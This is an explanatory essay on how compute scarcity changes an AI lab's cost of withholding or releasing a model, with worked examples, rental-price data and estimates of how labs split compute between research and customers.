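# How Compute Scarcity Changes an AI Lab's Incentives to Deploy or Withhold Models

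## What compute scarcity is and what a lab can do with a finished model

An AI company faces compute scarcity when it has more worthwhile uses for its computing power than chips to run them on. Compute is the computing power the company uses to train, study and run its models. It comes mostly from AI chips in data centres, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). The companies that build the most capable models, known as labs, include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each lab has to decide which work gets the chips and, whenever it finishes a new model, who may use it: everyone, a few chosen customers, its own staff or nobody. These decisions are connected, even if the first seems to be about business and the second, when the model may be dangerous, about safety. Withholding a model from the public leaves chips free for other work, and the value of that work depends on how short of chips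 the lab is.

### Why every answer takes chip time

A company that sells ordinary software can hand out another copy for almost nothing. Even an online service adds little cost per user. A heavy user of Google's office programs costs Google not much more than a light one, as the compute researcher Lennart Heim points out in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Large AI models are different because the chips in the data centre that hosts the model must do fresh work for each request. Running a finished model to answer requests, whether from customers or the lab's own staff, is called inference. If ten times as many people use a model ten times as heavily, Heim says, the lab needs close to a hundred times the compute.

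The work has two stages. A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage, prefill, the chips process all the tokens of the request in parallel and store intermediate results in memory. In the second, decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time, and for every step they have to read the model's parameters out of memory again. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the quantities for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, meaning that its developer has published the parameters and anyone with chips can run it. Its trillion parameters fill 500 gigabytes. Operators spread the cost of reading them by answering many users in one batch. Take a rack of 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Before any allowance for real-world losses, a batch of *B* requests takes roughly the longer of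 two times:

- arithmetic: 1.5 × *B* milliseconds
- moving data: 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds

Data movement limits speed up to about 870 simultaneous requests, and each additional request adds only half a millisecond. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit, and each additional request takes another 1.5 milliseconds of the whole rack's time.

Epoch AI estimated the rack's output at 400,000 tokens a second, after including real-world losses and a further speed-up technique. That is about 20 million tokens per GPU-hour (one AI chip running for one hour), or about 20,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Epoch AI's totals fall by a factor of 40 when the input is 128,000 tokens long, as in a long coding session, which would leave about 500 answers from the same GPU-hour.

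A single answer still costs little money. In September 2026, Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* put the cost of running open-weight models on rented chips at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, provided the chips are busy all the time. The rent is the same whether or not requests arrive, so the cost per token roughly doubles if the chips are busy only half the time.

### The competing uses of a lab's chips

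Serving customers is the most visible use of a lab's chips, but perhaps not the largest. Heim cites reports that about 60 percent of compute went to research and development. This includes experiments, data generation and training new models, and much of it goes to testing ideas well before any final training run.

Labs also run finished models internally. Staff use them to write code, and automated systems call them all day. This use can be large. According to Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. That is about 23 million tokens a second, or 2 percent of what Google was serving across all its platforms.

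Safeguards are measures that limit harmful use of a released model. Some, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, add little to the compute needed for each answer. Others, such as classifiers that screen requests and systems that monitor usage, are often models themselves and need chips whenever they run.

The remaining chips stand idle, some of them on purpose. Training runs around the clock, but customers' requests peak when people are awake, so a lab with enough chips for the peak has idle chips at night. It may also want to keep some chips free for surges and breakdowns. The lab can use the idle chips for research at night, as long as the research can stop again in the morning. The spare capacity that matters for release decisions is the chips that would stand idle at current prices and demand.

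A limit on chips is a binding constraint when it changes what the lab does, which happens when every chip is in use and one more would be worth more than it costs to run. Each use then has an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative the lab gives up. Suppose an hour on one chip could bring in $8 from customers or advance a research project by an amount the lab values at $12. Serving the customers then means giving up research worth $12. The shadow price of compute is what one more GPU-hour would be worth to the lab in its best available use. It can be well above the rent the lab pays, and it is zero when chips sit idle.

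A lab whose customers want more than it can serve can raise prices until enough of them leave. It can also ration, deciding whom to serve by some rule other than price alone. In the spring of 2026, labs seemed to Heim to prefer usage limits to higher prices.

### Why the supply of chips is slow to adjust

A lab that wants many more chips next month mostly has to get them from somebody who already has them, because new chips depend on a long chain of factories and building sites. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, and its customers were still asking for more. According to Heim, a chip factory that is not about 80 percent full ruins its owner, so TSMC reacts with disbelief when a lab asks for a hundred times more chips. Memory makers are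 short of the clean rooms they need, and the few firms able to build such factories are fully booked. Specialised plants then have to combine the processor and memory in a single package.

Finished chips need electricity and a building. Gas turbine sales had been flat for a decade before data-centre companies began buying, and turbine makers too hesitate to expand. A contributor to a CFA UK forum for investment professionals observes that grid connections, permits and construction can take years however much a buyer spends. The consultancy 451 Research estimates that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 to run the GPU servers due for shipment, according to 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

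Existing chips are tied up in contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by early 2026, on-demand rental, which customers can start and stop at will, had sold out for every type of GPU, and customers who held such capacity refused to give it up even after prices rose. The same surge in demand had raised the prices of memory, fibre-optic cable, data-centre space and turbines, so a buyer who overcame one shortage could expect to face another.

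Some of the shortage also comes from labs' choices about how much to build. Data centres are so expensive that a lab which builds too many wastes enormous sums, and no lab can forecast its demand well. Heim describes this as Anthropic's problem in particular. A cautious lab will therefore run short some of the time, even when chips are plentiful.

### Shortage at one lab and shortage across the industry

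In 2026 SpaceX, the rocket company that also develops the Grok models, could not make good use of its large data centre Colossus 1. Its engineers had run into delays and mismatched chips when they tried to connect it to the company's other data centres. SpaceX rented the whole facility to Anthropic, which was short of compute, for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg). Late that year, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported smaller cases, with brokers saying that some AI start-ups appeared to have committed to more servers than they needed.

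Release decisions depend partly on whether the shortage affects one lab or the whole industry. A lab that is short of chips in a loose market can rent more, so its shadow price can stay far above the market rent only for as long as it takes to sign a lease and move the work over. When the whole industry is short, a lab may be unable to rent a large enough cluster soon at any price it can afford, so it has to displace something it already runs in order to run anything new.

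### Epoch AI's estimate of supply and demand

Epoch AI published the most careful public attempt to measure the industry's position in May 2026. It starts with the Blackwell chips in place at the end of 2025, which included 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million newer GB300s and made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power. It then assumes they all serve Kimi K2.6 at a speed of at least 35 tokens a second per user.

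The batch arithmetic above gives a theoretical output. Epoch AI added speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them in a single step. It then fitted the result to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share the same design. In the fitted version, the chips reach 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated memory speed. The Blackwell chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion for requests with 25,000, and 500 million for requests with 128,000. For a fixed model and length of request, Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow about 3.4 times a year as companies install more and better chips.

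Demand is much harder to estimate, and Epoch AI relied on proxies. Google said it was serving 1.2 billion tokens a second, probably counting input as well as output. Exponential View, a research outfit, estimated the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both figures had been growing roughly tenfold a year. In a separate calculation based on heavy users, software engineers who use AI daily would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second if they all used it as intensively as staff at Meta or Apple reportedly may.

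Epoch AI concluded that Blackwell chips alone could have served every token processed worldwide in the spring of 2026, as long as requests were short or medium in length, so the evidence above doesn't show that the world had run out of chips by then. The case for a shortage rests on the long requests typical of coding agents, for which 500 million tokens a second is within the range of possible demand, and on how fast demand is growing relative to supply. If demand grows tenfold a year and supply grows 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year, and a fivefold surplus lasts only about 18 months.

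Epoch AI calls the estimates highly uncertain. Nobody outside the labs knows how large the models behind today's traffic are, or how much of the growth comes from small ones. Price changes over the period also changed demand. Efficiency gains reduce the demand for compute by letting a small model take over work from a large one, but they also increase it by making new uses affordable. The supply figure assumes that every Blackwell chip answers requests, although labs give perhaps 60 percent of their compute to research. It also leaves out the 60 percent of the world's AI computing power that comes from other chips. The first error overstates supply and the second understates it, so they could nearly cancel, though the research share describes labs and not every owner of chips.

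### Rental prices and the market in late 2026

Rents measure scarcity more directly, because they show what a renter will pay for one more GPU-hour. Carmen Li of the price-data firm Silicon Data says in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that rents fell for every kind of chip during 2025, then began rising in January 2026. SemiAnalysis tracked one-year contracts for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The rise continued into the autumn. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 percent from 1 October, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

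The market has softened since then. Parekh (2026) collects the signs in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. In Ornn's index of completed rental deals, the price of the B300, one of the newest Blackwell chips, has fallen 24 percent since mid-October, and the price of the B200 has fallen about 9 percent since early November. SpaceX cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, close to what its biggest customers already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX is offering them to new tenants at about $5 an hour, below the going rate of $6.53. The summary of The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* refers to "a sudden overhang of supply".

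This does not mean the shortage is over. B200 rents were higher in November than in May by 28 percent for immediate rental, 22 percent for 12-month contracts and 14 percent for 24-month contracts, according to Silicon Data figures reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (4 December). The smaller rise on longer contracts is consistent with an expectation that the shortage will partly ease. Anthropic's decision doesn't prove that it has chips to spare either, since H200s are an older type and a lab may drop them in favour of newer ones. Price changes may also depend on the size of the deployment. In EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, says that deployments of roughly 5,000 GPUs or fewer are getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters are getting more expensive. Musk has an interest in saying this because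 SpaceX rents out GPUs, but the claim agrees with where SpaceX made its cuts.

Compute in December 2026 costs more than it did in the spring but less than in October. A start-up can find a few thousand chips without much trouble. A lab that wants a very large connected cluster is probably still limited by supply, though less severely than two months ago.

### The choices for a finished model

A lab with a finished model can choose how many people get access to it. The main choices can be ranked from widest access to narrowest.

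| Choice | Who can use the model | What it asks of the lab's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | Anyone who signs up or pays | Inference for all comers, up to capacity |
| Public release with safeguards | Anyone, except for the requests that the safeguards block | The same, plus screening and monitoring |
| Restricted release | Chosen customers or agencies | Inference for a short list of users |
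| Internal use only | The lab's own staff and systems | As much inference as the lab allots itself |
| No use at all | Nobody | None |

Withholding a model means not offering it to the general public, so it covers the three lower rungs. Internal deployment, the use of a model by the lab's own staff and systems, often precedes or replaces a public release. The top two rungs overlap in practice, because a public model usually has some safeguards and the lab mainly chooses how many.

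The ladder ranks the choices by who can access the model, and chip use does not follow the same order. A lab that keeps a model to itself and runs thousands of copies for research may use more GPU-hours than a restricted release would. A withheld model can also reach the public indirectly through distillation, in which a lab trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Open-weight release, which is not on the ladder, gives the widest access and needs hardly any of the lab's own chips because other people supply the hardware, but the lab cannot take the model back.

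A chip shortage can reduce what a lab gives up by withholding a model it suspects is dangerous. If the lab has idle chips, it loses whatever customers would have paid above the cost of running the model. If its chips are all in use, the ones that would have served the new model are already earning money on an older one or advancing research, so the lab loses only the difference in value between the two uses. That favours caution, but the same shortage also raises the cost of every GPU-hour spent on screening and testing, and it rewards the release of any new model that earns more per chip than the old one. The best use of the chips freed by withholding a model may also be to run that model inside the lab, where the public cannot misuse it but where it can still do harm if it behaves badly.

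## What it costs to withhold a model when every chip is busy

The cost of withholding a model is the revenue the lab gives up minus the value of whatever else it does with the same chips. Suppose customers would use *h* GPU-hours of the new model and pay *r* dollars for each, and the best alternative use of an hour is worth λ dollars (λ is the Greek letter lambda). Then

cost of withholding = *h* × (*r* − λ)

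Scarcity raises λ, the shadow price of a GPU-hour plus its running cost. When the lab has idle chips, λ is only the running cost, mostly electricity. When every chip is in use, λ is what the displaced work would have earned.

Suppose a lab has running costs of $0.50 an hour and an old model that earns $4 an hour. A new premium model would earn $6 an hour on 30 hours of demand, all from customers who would otherwise buy nothing from the lab.

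- With spare chips, withholding costs 30 × ($6 − $0.50) = $165.
- With a full fleet, withholding costs 30 × ($6 − $4) = $60.

The model and its customers are the same in both cases. Withholding costs 64 percent less when every chip is busy because running the old model for the 30 hours already brings in $120.

Scarcity changes the cost of withholding less when more of the new model's demand comes from customers who would otherwise have bought the old one. Even for a lab with spare chips, these customers add only the $2 difference per hour. If they account for ten of the 30 hours, withholding costs that lab $130 instead of $165, while the lab with a full fleet still loses $60.

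### What goes into the value of an hour

The formula leaves out the purchase price or rent of the chips, because the lab pays it whichever model it runs. *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (Zhu, 2026) also leaves it out of a mathematical model of a company that serves several AI models from one fleet of chips. In that model, an answer costs its electricity plus a "shadow rent" for the chips, which is zero until the fleet is full. In Zhu's simulation of 512 chips with a realistic daily pattern of demand, the shadow rent was zero for 20 hours of the day and peaked at $1.51 per chip-hour in the evening.

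So a lab can be short of chips in the evening and have plenty at dawn. If the 30 hours of demand for the premium model were spread evenly over a day like Zhu's, only five would fall when chips are short, and withholding would cost 25 × $5.50 + 5 × $2 = $147.50. That is much closer to the cost with spare chips than to the cost with a full fleet. If a lab fills the quiet hours with research, its chips are all busy for more of the day.

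A lab with idle chips may also be able to sublet them, and then λ is at least the rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports mid-October H100 prices of $2.74 an hour in completed deals and a median of $3.53 in advertisements. At $2.74, withholding the premium model would cost about $98. The $165 applies only to chips that the lab can't put to any other use in time.

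When many uses compete for compute, the lab has to work out which of them a new model would displace. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) describes a method for dividing a fixed compute budget among many questions, which also works for a whole lab. The lab picks a trial price per hour of compute, drops every task worth less than it would cost at that price, and adds up the hours the remaining tasks need. It raises the price if the total exceeds the budget and lowers it if the total falls short.

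Imagine a lab with 100 hours to allocate and four kinds of work:

| Work | Hours it could use | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $9 |
| B | 50 | $5 |
| C | 30 | $4 |
| D | 60 | $2 |

At a trial price of $3, work A, B and C would take 120 hours, which is too many. At $4.50, A and B would take 90, which is too few. The price settles at $4, with the last ten hours going to C. Releasing the premium model would displace those ten hours of C first, then 20 hours of B. The release would bring in $180 and displace work worth $140, so withholding the model costs $40, not the $60 calculated by holding λ constant at $4.

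A large release thus raises λ as it rolls out. Zhu's simulation shows the same effect. When demand for the largest of three models rose by half at the busiest hour, the most profitable price for discounted work on the other two rose by 31 percent, although their own customers had not changed. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that when the fleet is full, scarcity adds nearly the same cost to every type of request, because all requests use the same capacity. This supports using a single λ for the whole lab at any given moment.

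Power is sometimes the scarce resource, rather than chips. *Locational Marginal Pricing of Compute* (2026) splits the cost of a request into energy, the site's power limit and GPU time. At a site that has reached its power limit, a lab should count the electricity a new model needs as well as the GPU hours.

### How realistic the example is

The example's figures are roughly the right size, though the revenue figures are somewhat dated. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026), which examines how cloud companies bill for AI reasoning, assumes that an eight-GPU server draws 10.2 kilowatts and that electricity costs $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. At about 20 cents per GPU-hour, that makes the example's running cost of $0.50 a generous estimate. Buying and housing the chip adds about $2.40 for each hour it is busy.

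Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion in revenue on $4 billion of inference compute while GPT-5 was its main model, or $1.50 per dollar of compute. At that rate, if a GPU-hour costs $2.60 in total, it earned about $3.90, close to the old model's $4.

Revenue per GPU-hour has probably risen since. In the blog post *Revenue per Megawatt*, the investor Tunguz estimates Anthropic's 2026 revenue at $50 million per megawatt of computing and the cost at $10 million to $15 million. At the same cost of $2.60 per GPU-hour, that would mean $9 to $13 of revenue per GPU-hour. The estimate is rough, but if it is close to right, λ at a busy lab is now many times the running cost, and the gap between a full fleet and one with spare capacity is wider than in the example.

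### Thompson's argument about opportunity cost

Electricity costs so little compared with what a chip can earn that it rarely determines whether a lab uses the chip. The technology analyst Ben Thompson develops this point into a general account of AI companies in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*.

Thompson starts with a factory that cost $1,000 and makes each extra widget for $10, its marginal cost. The owner will keep making widgets as long as they sell for more than $10, even at an accounting loss, because the $1,000 is already spent. Most internet companies have marginal costs close to zero, which is why they try to serve everyone. In January 2025 Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, argued that reasoning models had ended this era of near-zero marginal costs because they do a lot of extra computing before they answer.

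Thompson instead argues that opportunity cost is what has changed. Companies that own AI chips don't leave them idle to save electricity, so marginal cost still has little effect on their decisions. The hard decision is what to run, because chips serving one set of customers can't serve another at the same time.

Thompson and O'Laughlin disagree less than it seems, because they consider different time spans. Over a few weeks, a lab's supply of chips is roughly fixed, and the main cost of using a chip is the other use it displaces. Over a few years, the lab can order more chips, and each additional hour of service then costs it about $2.60, including the chip. O'Laughlin focuses on this long-run cost and expects AI to make the big cloud companies increasingly capital-intensive. Thompson partly agrees. He expects Anthropic to buy its way out of the shortage at high prices, and argues that it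 will have to charge more for its Claude models to cover the expense. A lab has weeks or months to decide whether to release a particular model, so Thompson's measure, the use displaced, is better for that decision.

It also explains why withholding the same model could cost one lab more than another. Thompson argues that ChatGPT's large consumer audience has become a burden on OpenAI, because businesses would pay more to run agents on the same chips. Meta has no cloud or enterprise business, so Thompson concludes that it can serve consumers at no opportunity cost. That goes too far, since Meta could still use the chips for research or rent them out. But Meta's λ may well be lower than OpenAI's. If so, withholding a consumer model that would earn both companies the same amount would cost Meta more.

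### How Microsoft divides its chips

Labs seldom disclose how they allocate compute, but Microsoft (2026) disclosed more than most on its earnings call of 28 January. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that new GPUs go first to the company's own products, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research and development, and that the remainder goes to Azure, which rents computing to other companies. Azure's revenue had grown 39 percent in a year. Hood said growth would have been "over 40" if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

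Hood did not say how far over 40, so the growth given up could be one percentage point or much more. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026) reports the first quarterly revenue figure Microsoft has published for Azure, $33.2 billion for the three months to September 2026. At that size, each percentage point of annual growth is worth about $220 million a quarter.

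Microsoft gave up that revenue because it valued the other uses more. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors to look at gross margin and customer lifetime value across all its products, and said the company did not want to maximise just one business. A lab that thinks this way should measure *r* and λ by the profit it expects over all the years a customer stays. A free user who may subscribe next year can then be worth more chips than this month's revenue would justify.

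The two executives had an obvious reason to describe slow growth as a choice. Microsoft's shares had fallen after hours, and one analyst on the call thought disappointment about Azure was part of the reason. But later results fit the executives' explanation. In July Microsoft reported that Azure had grown 43 percent, that demand still exceeded capacity, and that it had quickly sold the extra capacity it gained from greater efficiency and earlier deliveries.

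Hood also said in January that customers had already contracted for most of the useful life of many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying. A lab with similar commitments can't move the committed chips to a new model without breaking a contract, so their hours don't count as available in *h*.

### Models that need less chip time

The premium model brings in new customers, who all need chip time. A different kind of new model does the work that customers already want, only faster. Suppose the old model takes one hour to do a task for which customers pay $4, and the new model does it in half an hour for the same price.

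If customers want 100 tasks and the lab has spare chips, it can serve them all with either model. The old model takes 100 hours and the faster one takes 50, so a lab that withholds the faster model pays an extra $25 in running costs for the additional 50 hours but loses no revenue.

If the lab has only 100 hours and 200 tasks are waiting, the old model completes 100 tasks and earns $400. The faster model completes all 200 and earns $800 at the same running cost, so withholding it costs $400. The formula gives the same answer, with *h* = 100, *r* = $8 and λ = $4.

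| Cost of withholding | Spare chips | Full fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Premium model | $165 | $60 |
| Faster model | $25 | $400 |

Scarcity lowers the cost of withholding a model that earns little for the chip time it uses, and raises the cost of withholding one that gets more out of each chip. Microsoft's sales from freed-up capacity illustrate the second effect. Microsoft also reported in January that it had raised the throughput of one of its largest workloads by 50 percent. If customers were waiting, a gain of that size would let a chip hour that earned $4 earn $6. A lab with 100 fully booked hours would earn $200 more. A lab with spare chips and only 100 tasks to run would instead save 33 hours of running costs, or about $17.

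Bigger models often earn less per chip-hour. The LessWrong post *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* guesses that Anthropic's Mythos 5 uses 1.3 trillion parameters for each token, twice as many as the company's Opus 4.8. If that doubled the chip time per token, the lab would have to double the price to earn as much per chip-hour. Suppose the old model earns $4 per chip-hour and the lab can charge only 50 percent more per token for the bigger one. The bigger model then earns $3 per chip-hour. A lab with spare chips still gains $2.50 on each hour of new demand, but a lab whose chips are all busy loses $1 on every hour it moves from the old model to the bigger one, so it would withhold the bigger model from the public even if that model were perfectly safe.

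Chip time per token can be a misleading measure, though, because customers want finished work. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) compares models by the cost of a completed task, counting failed attempts. A model that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average. If the old model takes one hour per attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time, it needs 2.5 hours per finished task. A bigger model that takes two hours and succeeds 90 percent of the time needs about 2.2. PitchBook adds that a model which misreads a task tends to misread it again, so the simple formula makes the weaker model look better than it is. A lab short of chips can therefore lose the most finished work by withholding a large model, even if that model looks wasteful per token.

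### Where the simple formula falls short

The comparison between $165 and $60 assumes that scarcity changes λ but not *r*. That is reasonable when only one lab is short of chips. When the whole industry is short, customers have fewer alternatives, and the lab can charge more for everything. Chip rents show how fast this can happen. On 7 September, renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in Ornn's data, 22 percent more than a month earlier, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*.

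If the shortage lets the lab raise all its prices by half, the old model earns $6 an hour and the premium model $9, and withholding costs $90 instead of $60. Prices would have to reach 2.75 times their old level before withholding cost $165 again. A smaller increase is enough if customers bid up only the premium model, which then has to reach just $9.50 an hour. Some customers would probably pay that. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *AI Value Capture* that it has spent on Anthropic's models at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year and considers the money well spent. A lab that keeps its prices fixed and imposes usage limits gets none of this extra revenue, so its cost of withholding stays near $60.

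A lab can also release a new model to only some customers. Suppose the $6 average for the premium model comes from 10 hours of demand at $12 and 20 hours at $3. A lab with spare chips serves everyone and makes $165, as before. A lab with a full fleet would lose $1 on each of the $3 hours, so it serves only the high bidders and makes 10 × ($12 − $4) = $80. Withholding the model entirely would therefore cost that lab $80, a third more than the estimate based on the average price. Scarcity still lowers the cost of withholding, but it also makes a restricted release more profitable than a public one. Thompson sees this motive in Anthropic's decision to limit access to an earlier Mythos model.

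Some losses have nothing to do with GPU-hours. A lab that withholds its best model may lose reputation, data about how people use the model, the confidence of investors, and customers who leave for a rival. Call the total *F* and add it to the formula:

cost of withholding = *h* × (*r* − λ) + *F*

If *F* is $100, withholding the premium model costs $265 with spare chips and $160 with a full fleet. Scarcity still reduces the cost by $105, but that is a 40 percent reduction rather than 64 percent. For a lab that depends on its reputation for having the best model, *F* could be most of the total, in which case a chip shortage would make little difference.

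*F* is hard to estimate, and it isn't always large when a lab withholds a model. When Anthropic announced its restricted Mythos model, OpenAI sent some of its investors a note stressing its own lead in computing capacity, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Stratechery. OpenAI evidently thought that a model most people couldn't use might still impress investors. Releasing a model without enough chips can also damage a lab's reputation. In Zhu's simulation, each token the company fails to deliver at the promised speed costs it five times the token's price in refunds and lost goodwill. That multiple is an assumption, but Thompson describes a similar real case. Customers were already complaining that Anthropic had made Claude worse, and releasing Mythos more widely would have left even less compute for them.

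### When expected harm changes the decision

A lab that worries about danger has to compare the cost of withholding with the harm that a release might do. Let *E* be the expected harm in dollars: multiply the cost of each bad outcome by the probability that the release causes it, and add up the results. Count only harm that the lab would have to pay for or cares about for its own sake. The lab should release the model if

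*h* × (*r* − λ) + *F* > *E*

and withhold it otherwise. To keep the arithmetic simple, set *F* back to zero.

Suppose the lab puts the expected harm *E* from the premium model at $100. With spare chips it releases the model, because withholding would cost $165. With a full fleet it withholds the model, because that costs only $60, so in this case the shortage makes the lab more cautious. But if the expected harm is $30, the lab releases the model in both cases, and if it is $500, the lab withholds it in both. The shortage changes the decision only when *E* lies between $60 and $165.

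For the faster model, the same $100 of expected harm leads to the opposite decisions. The lab withholds the model when it has spare chips, because withholding costs only $25, but releases it when the fleet is full, because withholding would then cost $400. The shortage therefore makes the lab less cautious whenever the expected harm is between $25 and $400.

Estimates of harm from a new kind of model are very uncertain. Suppose a lab knows only that *E* lies between $1 and $10,000, with each tenfold step equally likely. The chance that the shortage leads the lab to withhold the premium model is then about 11 percent, and the chance that it leads the lab to release the faster model is about 30 percent. The exact numbers depend on the examples, but in general a modest change in the cost of withholding seldom changes the decision when harm is this uncertain, though efficient models can change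 that cost by a large amount.

Harm may also depend on how much people use the model. If each task carries the same small risk, a lab with few chips does less damage because it serves fewer people. The faster model would increase total harm, since a full fleet would complete 200 tasks with it and only 100 with the old one. At an expected harm of $1 per task, *E* would be $200 for the faster model, still well below the $400 at stake.

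The worst outcomes probably don't depend much on total use. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it warned that the spread of models this good at finding and exploiting software flaws could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. One determined attacker might need very little compute to cause such harm, because a single GPU-hour can yield thousands of answers. That attacker would still get access during a shortage that keeps out most ordinary customers.

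Most of this harm would fall on people outside the lab, which limits how much scarcity can affect the lab's decision. Suppose releasing the premium model would cause $2,000 of expected harm, but the lab takes only 2 percent of it into account. Then *E* is $40, and the lab releases the model whether its chips are busy or idle. If liability law or conscience raised the share to 5 percent, *E* would be $100, and the lab would withhold the model when its chips were all busy. With spare chips, it would withhold the model only if the share exceeded 8 percent.

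## Serving customers or doing research with the same chips

A lab that withholds a model usually keeps using it for its own research, and it can run more of that research on the chips that would have served customers. In that case λ, the value of a chip-hour in its best other use, is the value of that hour in research, and it determines how much the lab loses by withholding. No customer pays for research hours, so the lab has to estimate their value itself.

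### Where the last hour should go

A lab gets the most from a fixed number of GPU-hours when the last hour it gives to research is worth as much as the last hour it gives to customers. If the last hour is worth $9 in research and $5 with customers, moving an hour from customers to research gains $4. Each further move gains less, because the lab runs its most promising experiments first and turns away its lowest-paying customers first.

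Suppose a lab has 100 hours of chip time. The first hour of research is worth $12, and each further hour is worth 10 cents less. The first hour sold to customers is worth $8, and each further hour is worth 5 cents less. The lab should give 60 hours to research and 40 to customers, because the last hour of each is then worth about $6.

Now the lab finishes a new model that adds $3 to the value of every hour in which it runs, for researchers and customers alike. Leaving out running costs, the lab's best division of its hours depends on who may use the model:

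| What the lab does with the new model | Research hours | Customer hours | Value of the last hour | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves it | 60 | 40 | $6 | $820 |
| Uses it only inside the lab | 80 | 20 | $7 | $1,030 |
| Uses it inside and releases it | 60 | 40 | $9 | $1,120 |

Shelving the model costs the lab $300, but using it only internally costs $90. If the lab had 370 hours, enough for everything worth doing, using the model only internally would cost $570. The shortage therefore reduces what the lab loses by not releasing the model, as long as it can still use the model internally. The loss is even smaller if the model is especially good at AI research. For example, if the model adds $6 to a research hour and $3 to a customer hour, using it only internally costs $30, and the lab stops serving customers altogether.

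Withholding a model also speeds up research when chips are scarce. In the table, research gets 80 hours if the lab withholds the model and 60 if it releases it. A lab with 370 hours would give research 150 hours in either case, because research could not use more.

A lab can also move chips from research to serving customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave an example in a company video quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*. An image generator that OpenAI launched in March 2025 went viral, and the company did not have enough compute to meet demand. It took "a bunch of compute from research" to serve the new users, which Brockman called "sacrificing the future for the present". The surge in demand had made compute more valuable for serving customers than for research, at least for a while.

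Brockman had reasons to tell the story this way. Gizmodo reads the video partly as a justification for OpenAI's spending on data centres and partly as an excuse for falling behind Google. But if his account is right, a popular release can set back a lab's research even when the model is harmless. A lab that expects heavy demand therefore has a reason to wait for more chips before launching.

### Estimates of how labs divide their compute

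Most public estimates of the split are based on spending, and they don't all count the same things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its compute in 2025 for research and half for inference. Epoch AI has also published spending figures for Anthropic, from press reports, and for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, from their share listing documents. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) adds figures from Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public.

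| Company and period | Research share of compute spending | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 75% | Gan |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 60% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, 2025 | at least 62%, including free users and internal use | Gan |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least 73%, including free users and internal use | Gan |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 79% | Epoch AI |
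| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | 95% | Epoch AI |

The Chinese figures are high mainly because the two companies had few paying customers. Z.ai spent only $9 million on inference in six months.

A lab's research compute can grow even as research's share of the total falls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million a year later. If each year's shares applied to its year-end total, which is only roughly true, OpenAI's research compute tripled while its compute for serving users grew about ninefold.

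Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret. Paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, although the company says in the same filing that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. Anthropic may have valued more research above the revenue from serving more customers. Or it may have learned to serve customers with fewer chips, or given free users more compute. Because both figures are upper limits, the true share may also have fallen by less than 11 percentage points.

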